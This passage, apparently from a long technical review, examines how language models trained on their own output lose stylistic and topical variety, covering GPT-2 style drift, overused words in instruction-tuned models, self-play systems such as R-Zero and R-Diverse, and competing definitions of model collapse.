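The larger models changed differently. In Pythia-2.8B, depth-0 features rose by 345% on average, while depth-2 features fell by only 3% and subjunctives rose by 4%. In Pythia-1.4B, passives halved but parentheses became eight times as common, apparently because the model had drifted into forum-style text. Across the models, connectives, hedges and similar markers became more common relative to more complex constructions, but complex syntax collapsed mainly in GPT-2.

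Some common measures of complexity rose as GPT-2 used fewer passives. Its words became 25% longer and its parse trees 45% deeper. Liu attributes this to a shift from nested clauses to long chains of loosely connected ones. However, the number of subordinate clauses per sentence also rose by a third, which fits that account only if the sentences became longer. Liu's example of a late GPT-2 sentence also contains subordinate clauses, including a "that" clause, a "while" clause and an embedded question.

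### Rarity, sampling or grammar

Liu's explanation starts from a construction's depth, the number of grammatical choices it needs. "However" can open almost any sentence, while a passive needs a form of "be" and a rearranged subject and object. The model may choose differently at each step, so it writes slightly fewer complex constructions than it saw in training, and the next round has fewer examples to learn from. If each level of depth reduced a feature's frequency by 5% per round, then after ten rounds depth-1 features would keep 60% of their frequency, depth-2 features 36% and depth-3 features 21%. Liu also proposes that features which appear mainly under random sampling tend to become more frequent. GPT-2 used connectives 20 times as often when sampling as when it always took the most probable token.

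Rarity alone cannot explain the losses. The original GPT-2 produced roughly 4,000 passives and nearly 200 subjunctives in 3,000 texts, by Liu's counts. For those numbers, the drift formula gives a typical random change of about 5% for passives and 25% for subjunctives over ten rounds, but both fell by more than half. Across the five models, the rate of decline also had a stronger rank correlation with depth (0.54) than with starting frequency (0.23).

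Sampling settings matter more. Liu's main experiment used a temperature of 0.9, excluded unlikely tokens and penalised repeated ones. When Liu repeated it on GPT-2 for five rounds at a temperature of 1 without excluding any tokens, depth-0 features fell by about 11% instead of rising, and depth-2 features fell by 26.5%. The growth in connectives, hedges and dashes therefore seems to depend on the sampling settings, but the faster loss of depth-2 features does not seem to.

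The penalty on repeated tokens may also have contributed. By the last round, 98 of every 100 consecutive words were different, although words like "the" and "of" normally recur several times in a passage of that length. The penalty could also discourage repeated brackets and the repeated "was" in passive sentences. Liu did not test the penalty's effect separately.

The evidence for grammatical depth itself is mixed. Liu puts irregular past tense at depth 2 because those verbs tended to appear in embedded clauses in the sample, although "she went" needs no more structure than "she walked". Moving it to depth 1 does not remove the overall correlation. Exclamation marks, which are at depth 0, nearly vanished. Liu suggests that they were too rare to grow, starting at 1.03 per thousand tokens, but hedges started at 1.16 and grew. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation could be due to chance, and three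 shorter runs with different random seeds gave much weaker correlations, between 0.09 and 0.18.

Genre could produce a similar pattern. All 32 openings were plain statements, and the texts drifted towards essays, which use "however" often and rarely ask questions. The correlation remains when question marks and exclamation marks are excluded, but other features also vary by genre. In a control, Liu trained GPT-2 on new human text in every round, and the correlation with depth disappeared. This shows that the model's own text drives the change, but it doesn't separate the effect of grammar from the effects of genre or sampling.

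### Overused words and templates in instruction-tuned models

Instruction-tuned models share some of these habits but not all. Mahapatra (2026) found in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that 13 models, eight of them instruction-tuned or commercial, began sentences with "However" an average of 3.3 times as often as a reference corpus. They used parentheses only 23% as often. But they also used em dashes only 18% as often, whereas em dash use rose in GPT-2's loop. The reference corpus for most models, the Pile, includes computer code, which may inflate the baseline for punctuation.

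Models can also overuse complex grammar. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the guests", two to five times as often as people. Liu's theory predicts that embedded clauses like these should decline. Base versions of Llama wrote more like people, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that base models generally matched human variation better.

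Mahapatra nevertheless concludes that instruction tuning does not make style more distorted, because none of four base models differed significantly from its tuned version. This is weak evidence of no effect, because a few extreme features dominated the averages and left the test little chance of detecting a difference. The average overuse of features more than doubled in three of the four pairs.

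The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is clearer in vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The base model used the verb "underscore" about 4 times per million words, and the tuned model used it 125 times per million. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its output than in the real abstracts.

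Juzek and Ward suspected that human raters reward such words. They showed people pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few. People chose the version with many 52.4% of the time. If a filter kept the preferred text from each pair, a rare style with this advantage would become only 1.6 times as common after ten rounds. Preference training can amplify it much more. In the RLHF formula, the same preference multiplies the odds of the favoured style over the alternative by 2.6 when β is 0.1, and by about 25 when β is 0.03. A slight preference among raters could therefore produce heavy overuse. However, the two Llama versions also differ in their supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not prove that preference training was the cause.

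Models can overuse stock phrases even more heavily. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 stories by Gemma-3-12B with human writing. After common words such as "against" were removed, the sequence "heart hammered ribs" appeared about 1,200 times as often in the model's stories. Some models also used the pattern "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often as people. The overused phrases were similar within model families but differed between them.

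In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur across many texts. About 95% of model-written summaries of film reviews contained a common six-word template, compared with 46% of human-written ones. Differences in length explain part of the gap. Per word, OLMo-7B used about as many templates as people did, but Llama-3-70B used nearly four times as many. Templates were also common in synthetic training data. When OLMo followed prompts from Cosmopedia, a large synthetic dataset, 99% of its texts contained a template, compared with 83% when it continued ordinary documents.

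Three quarters of OLMo's templates were among the most common sequences in a sample of its pre-training data, and the model had learned them by its first saved checkpoint. Most of the templates therefore came from pre-training, though fine-tuning could still make a model use them more often.

Models also pick up templates from the model that wrote their training data. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that models trained on another model's answers reproduced its characteristic sequences of word types in new responses, even after the researchers removed formatting. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a model trained on answers from the strongest of several teachers wrote reasoning about as long as its teacher's but scored lowest of all the students, which suggests that a model can pick up its teacher's style without its skill.

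The problem persists in newer models. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, asked frontier and open models for mathematics exercises and essay feedback. With ordinary prompts, the models' output had a Self-BLEU score 78% higher than human-written text.

### Style under a filter

Some filters favour uniform style. In a variant of their story experiment, Guo and colleagues discarded the 20% of stories that a classifier rated least grammatically acceptable. Vocabulary and syntax then narrowed considerably faster, probably because the classifier preferred common phrasing. *SCAR* (2024) deliberately selects fine-tuning responses with a consistent style to make instruction tuning more efficient.

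A correctness check can also narrow style. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mathematics solutions written in two program formats and in ordinary prose, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Within one pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model was writing almost entirely in one of the program formats. The dominant format was usually the most accurate, but in one run the model converged on a less accurate format and its overall accuracy fell. Another model, pretrained on a single format, even converged on one kind of quotation mark around its program descriptions, although this choice does not affect the answer.

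Training on accepted answers had a milder effect. In each round, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions from 64 attempts per problem. The mix of formats shifted only slightly, and they think restarting from the original model limited the shift. Accuracy also improved less than with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stylistic habit that spread through a commercial training pipeline. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to score responses higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.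 The words also appeared in many of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, and that model used them more than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded responses become training data and reinforce the habit, but does not report how much of the increase this reuse caused.

Nobody seems to have repeated Liu's experiment with a filter. A check on final answers doesn't depend on connectives or passives, so the sampling settings might change them as they do without a filter. But if certain phrasings tend to accompany correct answers, the check could favour those phrasings, much as the reward in *Echo Chamber* favoured one format. It is also unknown whether a reward model that gives higher scores to a particular style would move a large instruction-tuned model steadily towards that style over many rounds, or the change would level off as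 it did for GPT-2's passives.

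## How topics narrow when the model writes the questions

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the range of meanings hardly changed over six rounds, probably because every model responded to the same human-written prompts. If the model also writes the questions, nothing outside it keeps the topics varied. As its questions narrow, it may stop writing any about tax, rather than just giving much the same advice about every tax problem.

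### Why a missing topic is hard to notice

With a fixed list of prompts, developers can find gaps in the data by checking which prompts have no acceptable response, as they could have done in the reranking experiment. When the model writes the questions, there is no such list to check. Every question has an answer, and a high share may pass the filter, even if the model never asked about a particular subject. Developers can find that gap only by comparing the questions with an outside collection or testing the trained model on the subject.

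Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 requests each without any examples, and calculated a Vendi Score for each set. The highest scores were 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. The 175 human-written seed tasks of Self-Instruct scored 20.0, even though a smaller set has less room for variety. Each model also favoured its own topics, so which topics are missing depends on which model writes the questions.

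Seed tasks helped. The score rose to 29.1 with the method that drew on the whole seed pool. Putting a few examples in the prompt, as Self-Instruct does, gave a score closer to the pool's own. None of these models trained on its own questions, so the experiment measures how narrow the range is before any training loop narrows it further.

### A proposer, a solver and a reward for middling difficulty

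In self-play, one copy of a model sets problems for another. The first is the proposer and the second is the solver. Most of the research on narrowing in this set-up examines R-Zero, a 2025 system that starts from a base model and no data at all. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe its loop, which repeats these steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of mathematics questions while the solver's weights stay fixed.
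2. The solver answers each question several times. The agreement, s, is the share of its answers that match the most common one.
3. The proposer receives a reward of min(s, 1 − s) for the question, minus a penalty for repetition, and reinforcement learning updates its weights.
4. The updated proposer writes a new set of questions, and a filter keeps those of middling difficulty, for instance with s between 0.3 and 0.8.
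5. The solver trains on these questions, with a reward for every answer that matches the majority.

If five of the solver's ten answers to a question agree, the proposer gets a reward of 0.5. The reward falls to 0.1 if nine agree and to zero if all ten do. The idea is that a question is too easy for the solver to learn from if it always gives the same answer, and too hard if it gives ten different ones.

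The repetition penalty uses BLEU to group similarly worded questions, then reduces each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. Newer systems have kept this design. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), for example, gives the penalty the same weight as R-Zero does.

Nothing in the reward refers to topics, so a proposer can do well with a single problem. Suppose it asks for the smallest n such that n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 4 and n + 2 by 5, then replaces the three divisors with others. If the solver's answers agree half the time, every version earns close to the maximum. The table compares three batches of 100 questions:

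| Batch | Agreement | Reward before penalty | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 different problems | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| One problem, all in similar words | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| One problem in 20 wordings, five questions each | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The penalty punishes the second batch heavily, but the third earns more than the batch of 100 different problems.

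The reward puts some pressure on the proposer to change its questions, because as the solver masters a template, its answers agree more often and the proposer earns less. However, the proposer can often restore the difficulty by adding a condition, without moving to another kind of problem. Li and colleagues print five number theory questions from successive R-Zero rounds to show how the difficulty grows. All five ask for the smallest integer or prime with certain properties, and the last one defines a new class of "super-divisible" numbers.

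The first of the five questions has no solution. It asks for the smallest n for which n² has exactly twice as many divisors as n, but a square always has an odd number of divisors, and twice any whole number is even. Answers to an impossible question can still agree moderately often, so the reward cannot distinguish a hard question from a faulty one.

### Shrinking variety in R-Zero

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tracked R-Zero's questions during training. The questions' diversity score for two-word sequences fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but only as the questions became much longer, so Yu, Liang and colleagues do not count the rise as a recovery.

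The questions also became harder, as measured by the growing share that Qwen3-8B-Base got wrong when checked against reference answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yu, Liang and colleagues attribute this too mainly to length, which they regard as a way to raise the reward without requiring deeper reasoning.

R-Few, an alternative to R-Zero, shows the proposer up to five human-written examples before it writes a question. The examples come from a random 1% or 5% sample of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web, so the 1% sample has about 2,300. With these examples, the questions' diversity and length stayed stable. Over nine benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7 with R-Zero, 55.1 with R-Few using the 1% sample, and 56.7 with R-Few using the 5% sample.

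The examples may not explain all of R-Few's gains. Its solver also trains on the human questions, which could raise its scores even if the generated questions were no different. The proposer also gets a short stage of supervised fine-tuning first, and its prompt allows a problem from any school or university subject, whereas R-Zero's specifies competition mathematics.

### Variety over time and variety of skill

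According to Li and colleagues, the repetition penalty in R-Zero has two weaknesses. It compares questions only within one batch, so the proposer can reuse an old template in a later round without being penalized. It also compares only wording, so it may miss questions that are worded differently but need the same skill. In their R-Zero runs, the penalty fell over the rounds while two broader measures of repetition rose.

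In one of their examples, the task is to count the ways to paint ten houses in a row with three colours so that no two adjacent houses match. In another, a mayor assigns ten colours to twenty numbered houses under the same restriction. The formula k(k − 1)^(n − 1), for k colours and n houses, gives both answers.

A second example is less convincing. Li and colleagues give three versions of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" and say that a BLEU comparison might treat them as different. But the first two share a run of 14 words, which gives a BLEU score of roughly 0.7, high enough for many penalties to group them. The questions came from different rounds, so they illustrate the lack of memory better than the weakness of BLEU.

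R-Diverse stores every question from the proposer that passed the difficulty filter in earlier rounds, and penalises a new one if it is too close to any single stored question or to the stored questions on average. The single-question comparison catches direct repeats, while the average discourages new questions in areas the proposer has already covered heavily. R-Diverse also draws 30% of the solver's training data from earlier rounds so that the solver keeps its old skills as the questions change.

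The other remedy measures similarity between programs that solve the questions, rather than between the questions themselves. A coding model translates each question into a short Python program that takes the numbers as inputs and uses neutral names such as x and y in place of apples or rabbits. An embedding model then compares the programs. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits should therefore be rated as similar to one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles.

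To test the result, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether each new question duplicated any of its three nearest neighbours from earlier rounds. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% for R-Diverse. The absolute figures are high because they told GPT-4o to count a shared technique as duplication and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. Some increase is natural because the stored collection grows each round, yet R-Diverse's share fell. But the neighbours came from the same program embeddings that R-Diverse trains against, so the test could miss duplicates if the proposer had learned to make similar problems look different in those embeddings.

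Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, developed as follows:

| System | Base model | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |

R-Zero lost almost all its gains. R-Diverse scored 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison of programs, so either method alone seems to prevent most of the decline. The difference was smaller with the 8-billion-parameter model, where R-Zero ended at 53.1 and R-Diverse at 56.5.

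R-Diverse's new questions stayed at the target difficulty throughout, with the previous round's solver answering between 47% and 51% of them correctly in each round. A developer who monitors only the solve rate would see little change if the questions narrowed from many templates to one.

### Removing words at random

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, prevent the proposer from relying on fixed phrases. For each batch, a script picks a new random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the proposer's vocabulary and sets their probability to zero, except for tokens required for the output format. If a template depends on ten particular tokens and 25% of the vocabulary is blocked, all ten are available in about 6% of batches (0.75^10). The restriction applies while the proposer trains and while it writes questions for the solver.

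A five-round experiment compared ordinary R-Zero with a version in which 25% of the tokens were missing. Ordinary R-Zero narrowed mostly between the first and second rounds, after which its Vendi Score stayed flat. Its Self-BLEU barely changed throughout, so a developer who checked only wording would have missed the narrowing. In the version with missing tokens, Self-BLEU was about half as high and the Vendi Score was about 15 points higher. The 8-billion-parameter proposer also used 2,868 different tokens instead of 1,881, even though fewer were available at any one time.

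In Dineen and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary proposer seems to have become narrow without becoming good at its task. In the last round, only 6.4% of its roughly 8,000 questions at the larger model size fell in the difficulty range that earns any reward, compared with 17.6% under dropout. This fits poorly with their claim that the ordinary proposer settles on questions that satisfy the reward.

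More varied questions might include more nonsense. The proposer's own answers were right less often with dropout, 32% compared with 38% without it. But dropout still raised the Vendi Score when only questions that GPT-4.1-mini could answer, and whose stated answer it judged right, were counted. The increase was 7.1 with the smaller model and 2.8 with the larger. The smaller model gives better evidence because its two sets of questions were almost equal in size. With the larger model, the dropout set was twice as large, which can raise the score by itself.

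At 8 billion parameters, the solver's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 39.4 to 43.8. At 4 billion, removing 15% of the tokens raised it from 38.3 to 39.3, but removing 25% lowered it to 36.5. The biggest improvement was on AMC, a set of American competition problems, where accuracy rose from 40.8 to 51.7. The standard errors were 7.7 and 3.6, so chance could explain that improvement.

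Variety's role in these gains is also uncertain. Two other methods, which limit how fast the proposer's token choices become predictable, raised the larger solver's average to about 41.5. That is about half of the improvement, yet their questions stayed within 2% of ordinary R-Zero's in length, vocabulary and numerical content.

In a separate test without the live loop, Dineen and colleagues trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on the final questions from each larger proposer, keeping only those whose answers GPT-5 mini confirmed. The model averaged 41.3 with the dropout questions and 38.2 with the ordinary ones. This supports the view that dropout produced better questions, but it does not show which property made them better.

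### Cases where self-play kept more of its range

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) reports a more favourable result. A person names a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic, and a single model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer earns a reward of 1 for a question unless the solver's answers all agree or all differ. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations.

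In this system, the proposer writes questions one at a time during training. Chen and colleagues compared that with writing 6,400 arithmetic questions beforehand, in 400 batches of 16. Although the prompt for the batches asked for a wide range of difficulty, a two-dimensional plot showed much less spread among these questions than among those written during training, and the solver learned less from them.

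Chen and colleagues think the proposer's training explains the difference, because the reward gives it a working measure of difficulty, whereas an instruction to be diverse is vague. Another of their experiments casts doubt on this, because when they never updated the proposer but still had it write questions during training, multiplication accuracy was 93%, within the margin of error of the full system. Writing questions in batches may have caused the narrowing, since the model writes each question after the earlier ones in the batch and can imitate them.

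This was also an easy case for topic diversity. A person had fixed the topic, and the proposer only had to vary numbers and operations within it. Training lasted 100 steps. R-Zero, by contrast, covers all of competition mathematics, where entire areas can disappear.

The second favourable case comes from *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which one model proposes programming tasks and solves them. Running the code gives the true answer, so the solver does not need a majority vote. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, measured the model's entropy in each role, which is higher when the model spreads probability over more possible next tokens. With models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, entropy stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role throughout training.

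The comparison is limited evidence about topics. Writing a new task leaves more choices open than solving a given one, so some gap in entropy between the roles is expected. A proposer could also have high entropy because it puts unpredictable numbers into the same template. The model's overall entropy still fell, though it fell less when Chae and colleagues stopped updating the proposer, perhaps because the shared model then received only half the training pressure.

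They also replaced the proposer's reward with one that peaks when half of the attempts succeed, much like R-Zero's, which peaks when half of the answers agree. This hardly changed the entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%. Rewarding medium difficulty is therefore not enough by itself to cause a collapse, at least when a program can verify the answers.

### Tasks without a checker

Agreement between a solver's answers can measure difficulty in any subject where questions have short, definite answers, and R-Few uses it for questions from many school and university subjects. But an open-ended request, such as one for a condolence letter, has many good answers, so a solver's answers almost never match, and no program can count the successes. Designers have to find another signal of difficulty, and the proposer then adapts to the flaws of that signal.

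One substitute is a judge model's score. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) rewards the proposer with 1 minus the average score of the solver's responses, less the usual BLEU penalty. The reward keeps rising as the scores fall, rather than peaking at intermediate scores, so a confused request that leads to poor responses can receive a higher reward than a difficult but sensible one. A later filter helps by giving the solver only the tasks whose responses differ most in score, but it does not change the proposer's reward.

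Judges also make systematic mistakes. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. Without a rubric, GPT-5.1 chose the right response 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 36%; with one, both reached 75%. A proposer trained against such a judge could drift towards topics where the judge is unreliable, without any sign of this in the scores.

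A fixed judge also limits training, which stops being useful once the judge can no longer tell the solver's responses apart. Chu and colleagues therefore train the judge too, on pairs of responses whose ranking they infer from how the model produced them. For example, they assume that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. Their system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and a similar system declined after two. That is evidence of more durable learning, but benchmark scores do not measure whether the range of requests stayed wide.

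A similar system, *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses no judge. The proposer writes a question together with a hint, and the solver first answers without the hint. The proposer's reward is the average drop in the log-probability of that answer's tokens once the hint is in the prompt. If each token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward is log(0.5/0.4), or 0.22. Both useful and misleading hints can produce such a drop. *G-Zero* also subtracts a penalty for hints longer than about 200 characters, because the proposer could otherwise raise its reward just by writing longer hints.

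Both systems still use BLEU to detect repetition, so a proposer could ask for condolence letters to a neighbour, a colleague and a cousin, wording each request differently, and receive almost no penalty. R-Diverse can detect such repetition in mathematics because it can turn a problem into a program, but a condolence letter has no solution procedure to turn into one.

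## How diversity loss differs from model collapse

Over five rounds, R-Zero's questions became more repetitive and its solver lost almost all of its gains in accuracy. Researchers use "model collapse" for both the loss of variety and the loss of quality. A developer who tracks only accuracy can miss the loss of variety. Tracking only variety is also unreliable, because nonsense can look like an improvement.

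### Eight definitions of model collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. In the table, error means the average loss on real data. A mode is a large cluster of similar examples, and the tails are the rare examples.

| Definition | What has to happen | Does it include narrowing? |
|---|---|---|
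| Catastrophic rise in error | Error rises sharply, with no agreed threshold | Only through its effect on error |
| Any rise in error | Error is higher than after training on real data alone | Only through its effect on error |
| Diverging error | Error keeps growing without limit | Only through its effect on error |
| Vanishing variance | Outputs approach a single point | Yes, in the extreme |
| Changed scaling law | More data no longer improves the model at the usual rate | No, though lost rare kinds can cause it |
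| Lost or merged modes | A major kind disappears or blends into another | Yes |
| Lost tails | Rare kinds disappear | Yes |
| Invented data | The model produces things that real data never contain | No |

Researchers usually report a language model's error as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Narrowing can raise perplexity even when every answer is right. Suppose that when asked to name a tree, half of people say oak and the other half say birch. A model that gives each answer half the time has a perplexity of 2 on the human answers. A model that says oak 99% of the time and birch 1% of the time has a perplexity of about 10, because it gives a probability of only 1% to the answer half of people choose. This model has collapsed under the second definition, even though all its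 answers are correct.

Error can also rise for reasons unrelated to variety. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) analysed a loop that fits a bell curve to n samples from the previous curve. They proved that the variance shrinks to zero while the expected squared distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out that this growth comes from random movement of the curve's centre. If the original variance is σ², the expected squared shift after t rounds is tσ²/n. This is an average over many runs, dominated by a few in which the variance grows. In almost every run, the variance shrinks, so the centre moves in smaller steps and settles.

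In another of their examples, a regression model trains on its own predictions together with all earlier data. Its error rises towards a ceiling of π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. This counts as collapse under the second definition but not the third, and the model loses no variety.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues expect that future models will lose some rare data and some modes, but that their error will not diverge. They regard diversity loss as a problem that is already happening. Their forecast is for pre-training on web data, where old text stays available, so it is less reassuring for loops such as ReST-EM, which replace their data every round.

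### Quality, filters, rare kinds and recovery

Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that collapse always makes a model perform worse. Narrowing doesn't have to, since accuracy rose for several rounds in the loops that Wu and colleagues ran, even as correct solutions became more alike. This distinction is useful if quality means accuracy, but less useful if it means perplexity on human text, as the oak example shows.

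Most experiments that report collapse have no filter, so the model's mistakes enter the next round's data. A filter removes many of the mistakes but adds selection. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares loops with and without a filter. For ten rounds, Llama-2-7B wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on all of them, on a random 70%, or on the 70% that a larger model scored highest for coherence and for how well a reader could recover their content. They tested each model on COGS, which measures how well a model handles familiar words in new combinations, and counted irregular verb forms such as "wrung".

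| Measure | Start | No filter, round 3 | No filter, round 10 | Quality filter, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS accuracy | 34% | 39% | 21% | 41% |
| Change in irregular verb forms | – | −11% | −43% | −15% |

With the quality filter, the model became more accurate while still losing irregular verbs, so its output narrowed without a fall in quality. The random filter made almost no difference to a related measure of sentence structure, so training on less text does not explain the quality filter's benefit. However, accuracy with the quality filter peaked at 44% in round 5, so the filter may only have delayed the decline.

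The filter's knowledge also limits the model. In the theory of *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), a model trained on data filtered by an imperfect verifier eventually converges to the verifier's knowledge, and a more selective verifier changes only the speed of convergence.

Rare kinds of response can become rarer or disappear. If training halves the share of every rare kind, a developer can find as many examples as before by sampling twice as many responses. If training removes them, sampling more won't recover them, so more synthetic data can't improve the model on those kinds. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes the changed-scaling account in these terms, with the tail cut off instead of evenly thinned. Top-p sampling can cut off the tail even when the model still gives the rare kinds some probability.

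Shumailov and colleagues call the defects of collapse irreversible, and Xie and Hu consider recovery nearly impossible. This makes sense for a loop without outside data, since a model cannot relearn what its training data no longer contain. But a developer who has kept the original model can start again from it.

Narrowing can be easier to reverse than model collapse. Olmo 3's Instruct line regained some diversity when its developers trained it on data from more sources. But changing the prompt may not be enough. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), instruction-tuned models wrote much less varied stories than base models, even when they brainstormed ideas first or were told to write several diverse stories together. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that stronger training pressure makes models harder to steer through the prompt. Reversibility is therefore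 a weak way to tell the two apart, because a model that has only narrowed may also need retraining.

### OLMo-2 trained on its own text

Papers that report improvement from self-training tend to use capable models, carefully designed prompts and task scores. Papers that report collapse tend to use small models, plain text generation and perplexity. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, combined capable models with plain generation to find out which of these differences matters. In each of three rounds, versions of OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters wrote a billion tokens and then continued their pre-training on them. The models wrote either from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real passage. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model:

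| Model | Average score on six benchmarks | Perplexity on pre-training data | Diversity of generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9 | 11.0 | 0.242 |
| Round 3, empty prompt | 58.6 | 11.8 | 0.218 |
| Round 3, 3-token opening | 58.4 | 12.0 | 0.200 |
| Round 3, 64-token opening | 59.0 | 12.0 | 0.195 |

The larger model's average score fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Its perplexity improved after one round with an empty prompt, but in a control experiment, what seems to be the same model had slightly worse perplexity than the original model, so the improvement may not be real.

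Training on a billion tokens of real text raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3, so the training settings do not explain the decline. Filtering by perplexity did not help. The researchers had the 7-billion-parameter model write three times as much text and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, scores were between 59.5 and 59.9, no better than the original.

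The run with the least varied text had the best benchmark score of the three. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a lack of diversity is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline and point to the quality of the text instead. With an empty prompt, GPT-4o preferred the original pre-training text to the smaller model's text in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three. But Nakamura and colleagues measured diversity by average embedding distance, which can miss large losses. Diversity and scores also both fell over the rounds in each of the smaller model's runs, so the loss of diversity may have contributed to the decline.

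They attribute successful self-improvement to human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. This fits ReST-EM, which relied on known answers and program tests. But they did not test such a pipeline, so their experiment cannot show which part produces the gains. They also did not really test sharpening, which needs no outside information, because the perplexity filter compared unrelated passages instead of several answers to the same question.

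### Four cases that separate the two

| Case | Narrowing? | Model collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises and variety falls | Yes | Only if lost kinds or higher perplexity on human text count |
| Incoherent text has high variety scores | Not by those scores | Yes, as invented data and usually as rising error |
| Text stays fluent but facts fail | Not necessarily | Yes, if error includes factual accuracy |
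| Averages stay stable but rare topics vanish | Yes | Yes as lost tails, no as a large rise in error |

The first case describes many of the filtered loops in earlier sections. The second can occur because unrelated nonsense gets high diversity scores. Shumailov and colleagues found both narrowing and nonsense when they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own continuations. Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. After nine rounds, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

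Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) examine the third case in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on short passages. The previous round's model had written 25%, 50% or all of the passages, and the rest came from Wikipedia. They then asked each model 500 questions about history, geography, religion and general facts. They describe three stages. At first, the model keeps its factual knowledge. Then its accuracy falls, though it still answers confidently and in the requested format. Finally, accuracy drops to about the level of guessing and the text becomes incoherent.

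One question was about Spanish motives in America, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés. The original model correctly chose territorial expansion with a probability of 0.999. After four rounds with half synthetic data, the model chose "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.93. With only synthetic data, it wrote about "a brutal and brutal spectacle" and chose none of the options.

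The timing also depended on the form of the instruction. When half the data was synthetic and the questions were about American history, the model failed on prompts with solved examples by about round 6, on plain questions by round 7 and on requests for a short answer by round 8. The same model could therefore seem to have collapsed with one prompt and still work with another.

These results come from one small model, and some of the numbers conflict. The plotted accuracies for the three prompt types never exceed about 0.35, while the appendix gives averages between 0.41 and 0.72. Some of the accuracy loss may also be ordinary forgetting. When the researchers used only passages related to world religions, accuracy on religion questions fell by 0.05 percentage points per round, versus 0.84 points with general passages. The vocabulary also narrowed, especially with only synthetic data, but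 this cannot explain why the facts were wrong, because answers can be equally narrow whether they are right or wrong.

In the fourth case, an average hides the loss. If tax questions make up 1% of a test and accuracy on them falls from 80% to zero, the overall score drops by 0.8 points, and a one-point gain on the other questions more than offsets the drop. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes the early phase of collapse as one in which rare patterns fade while average performance seems stable.

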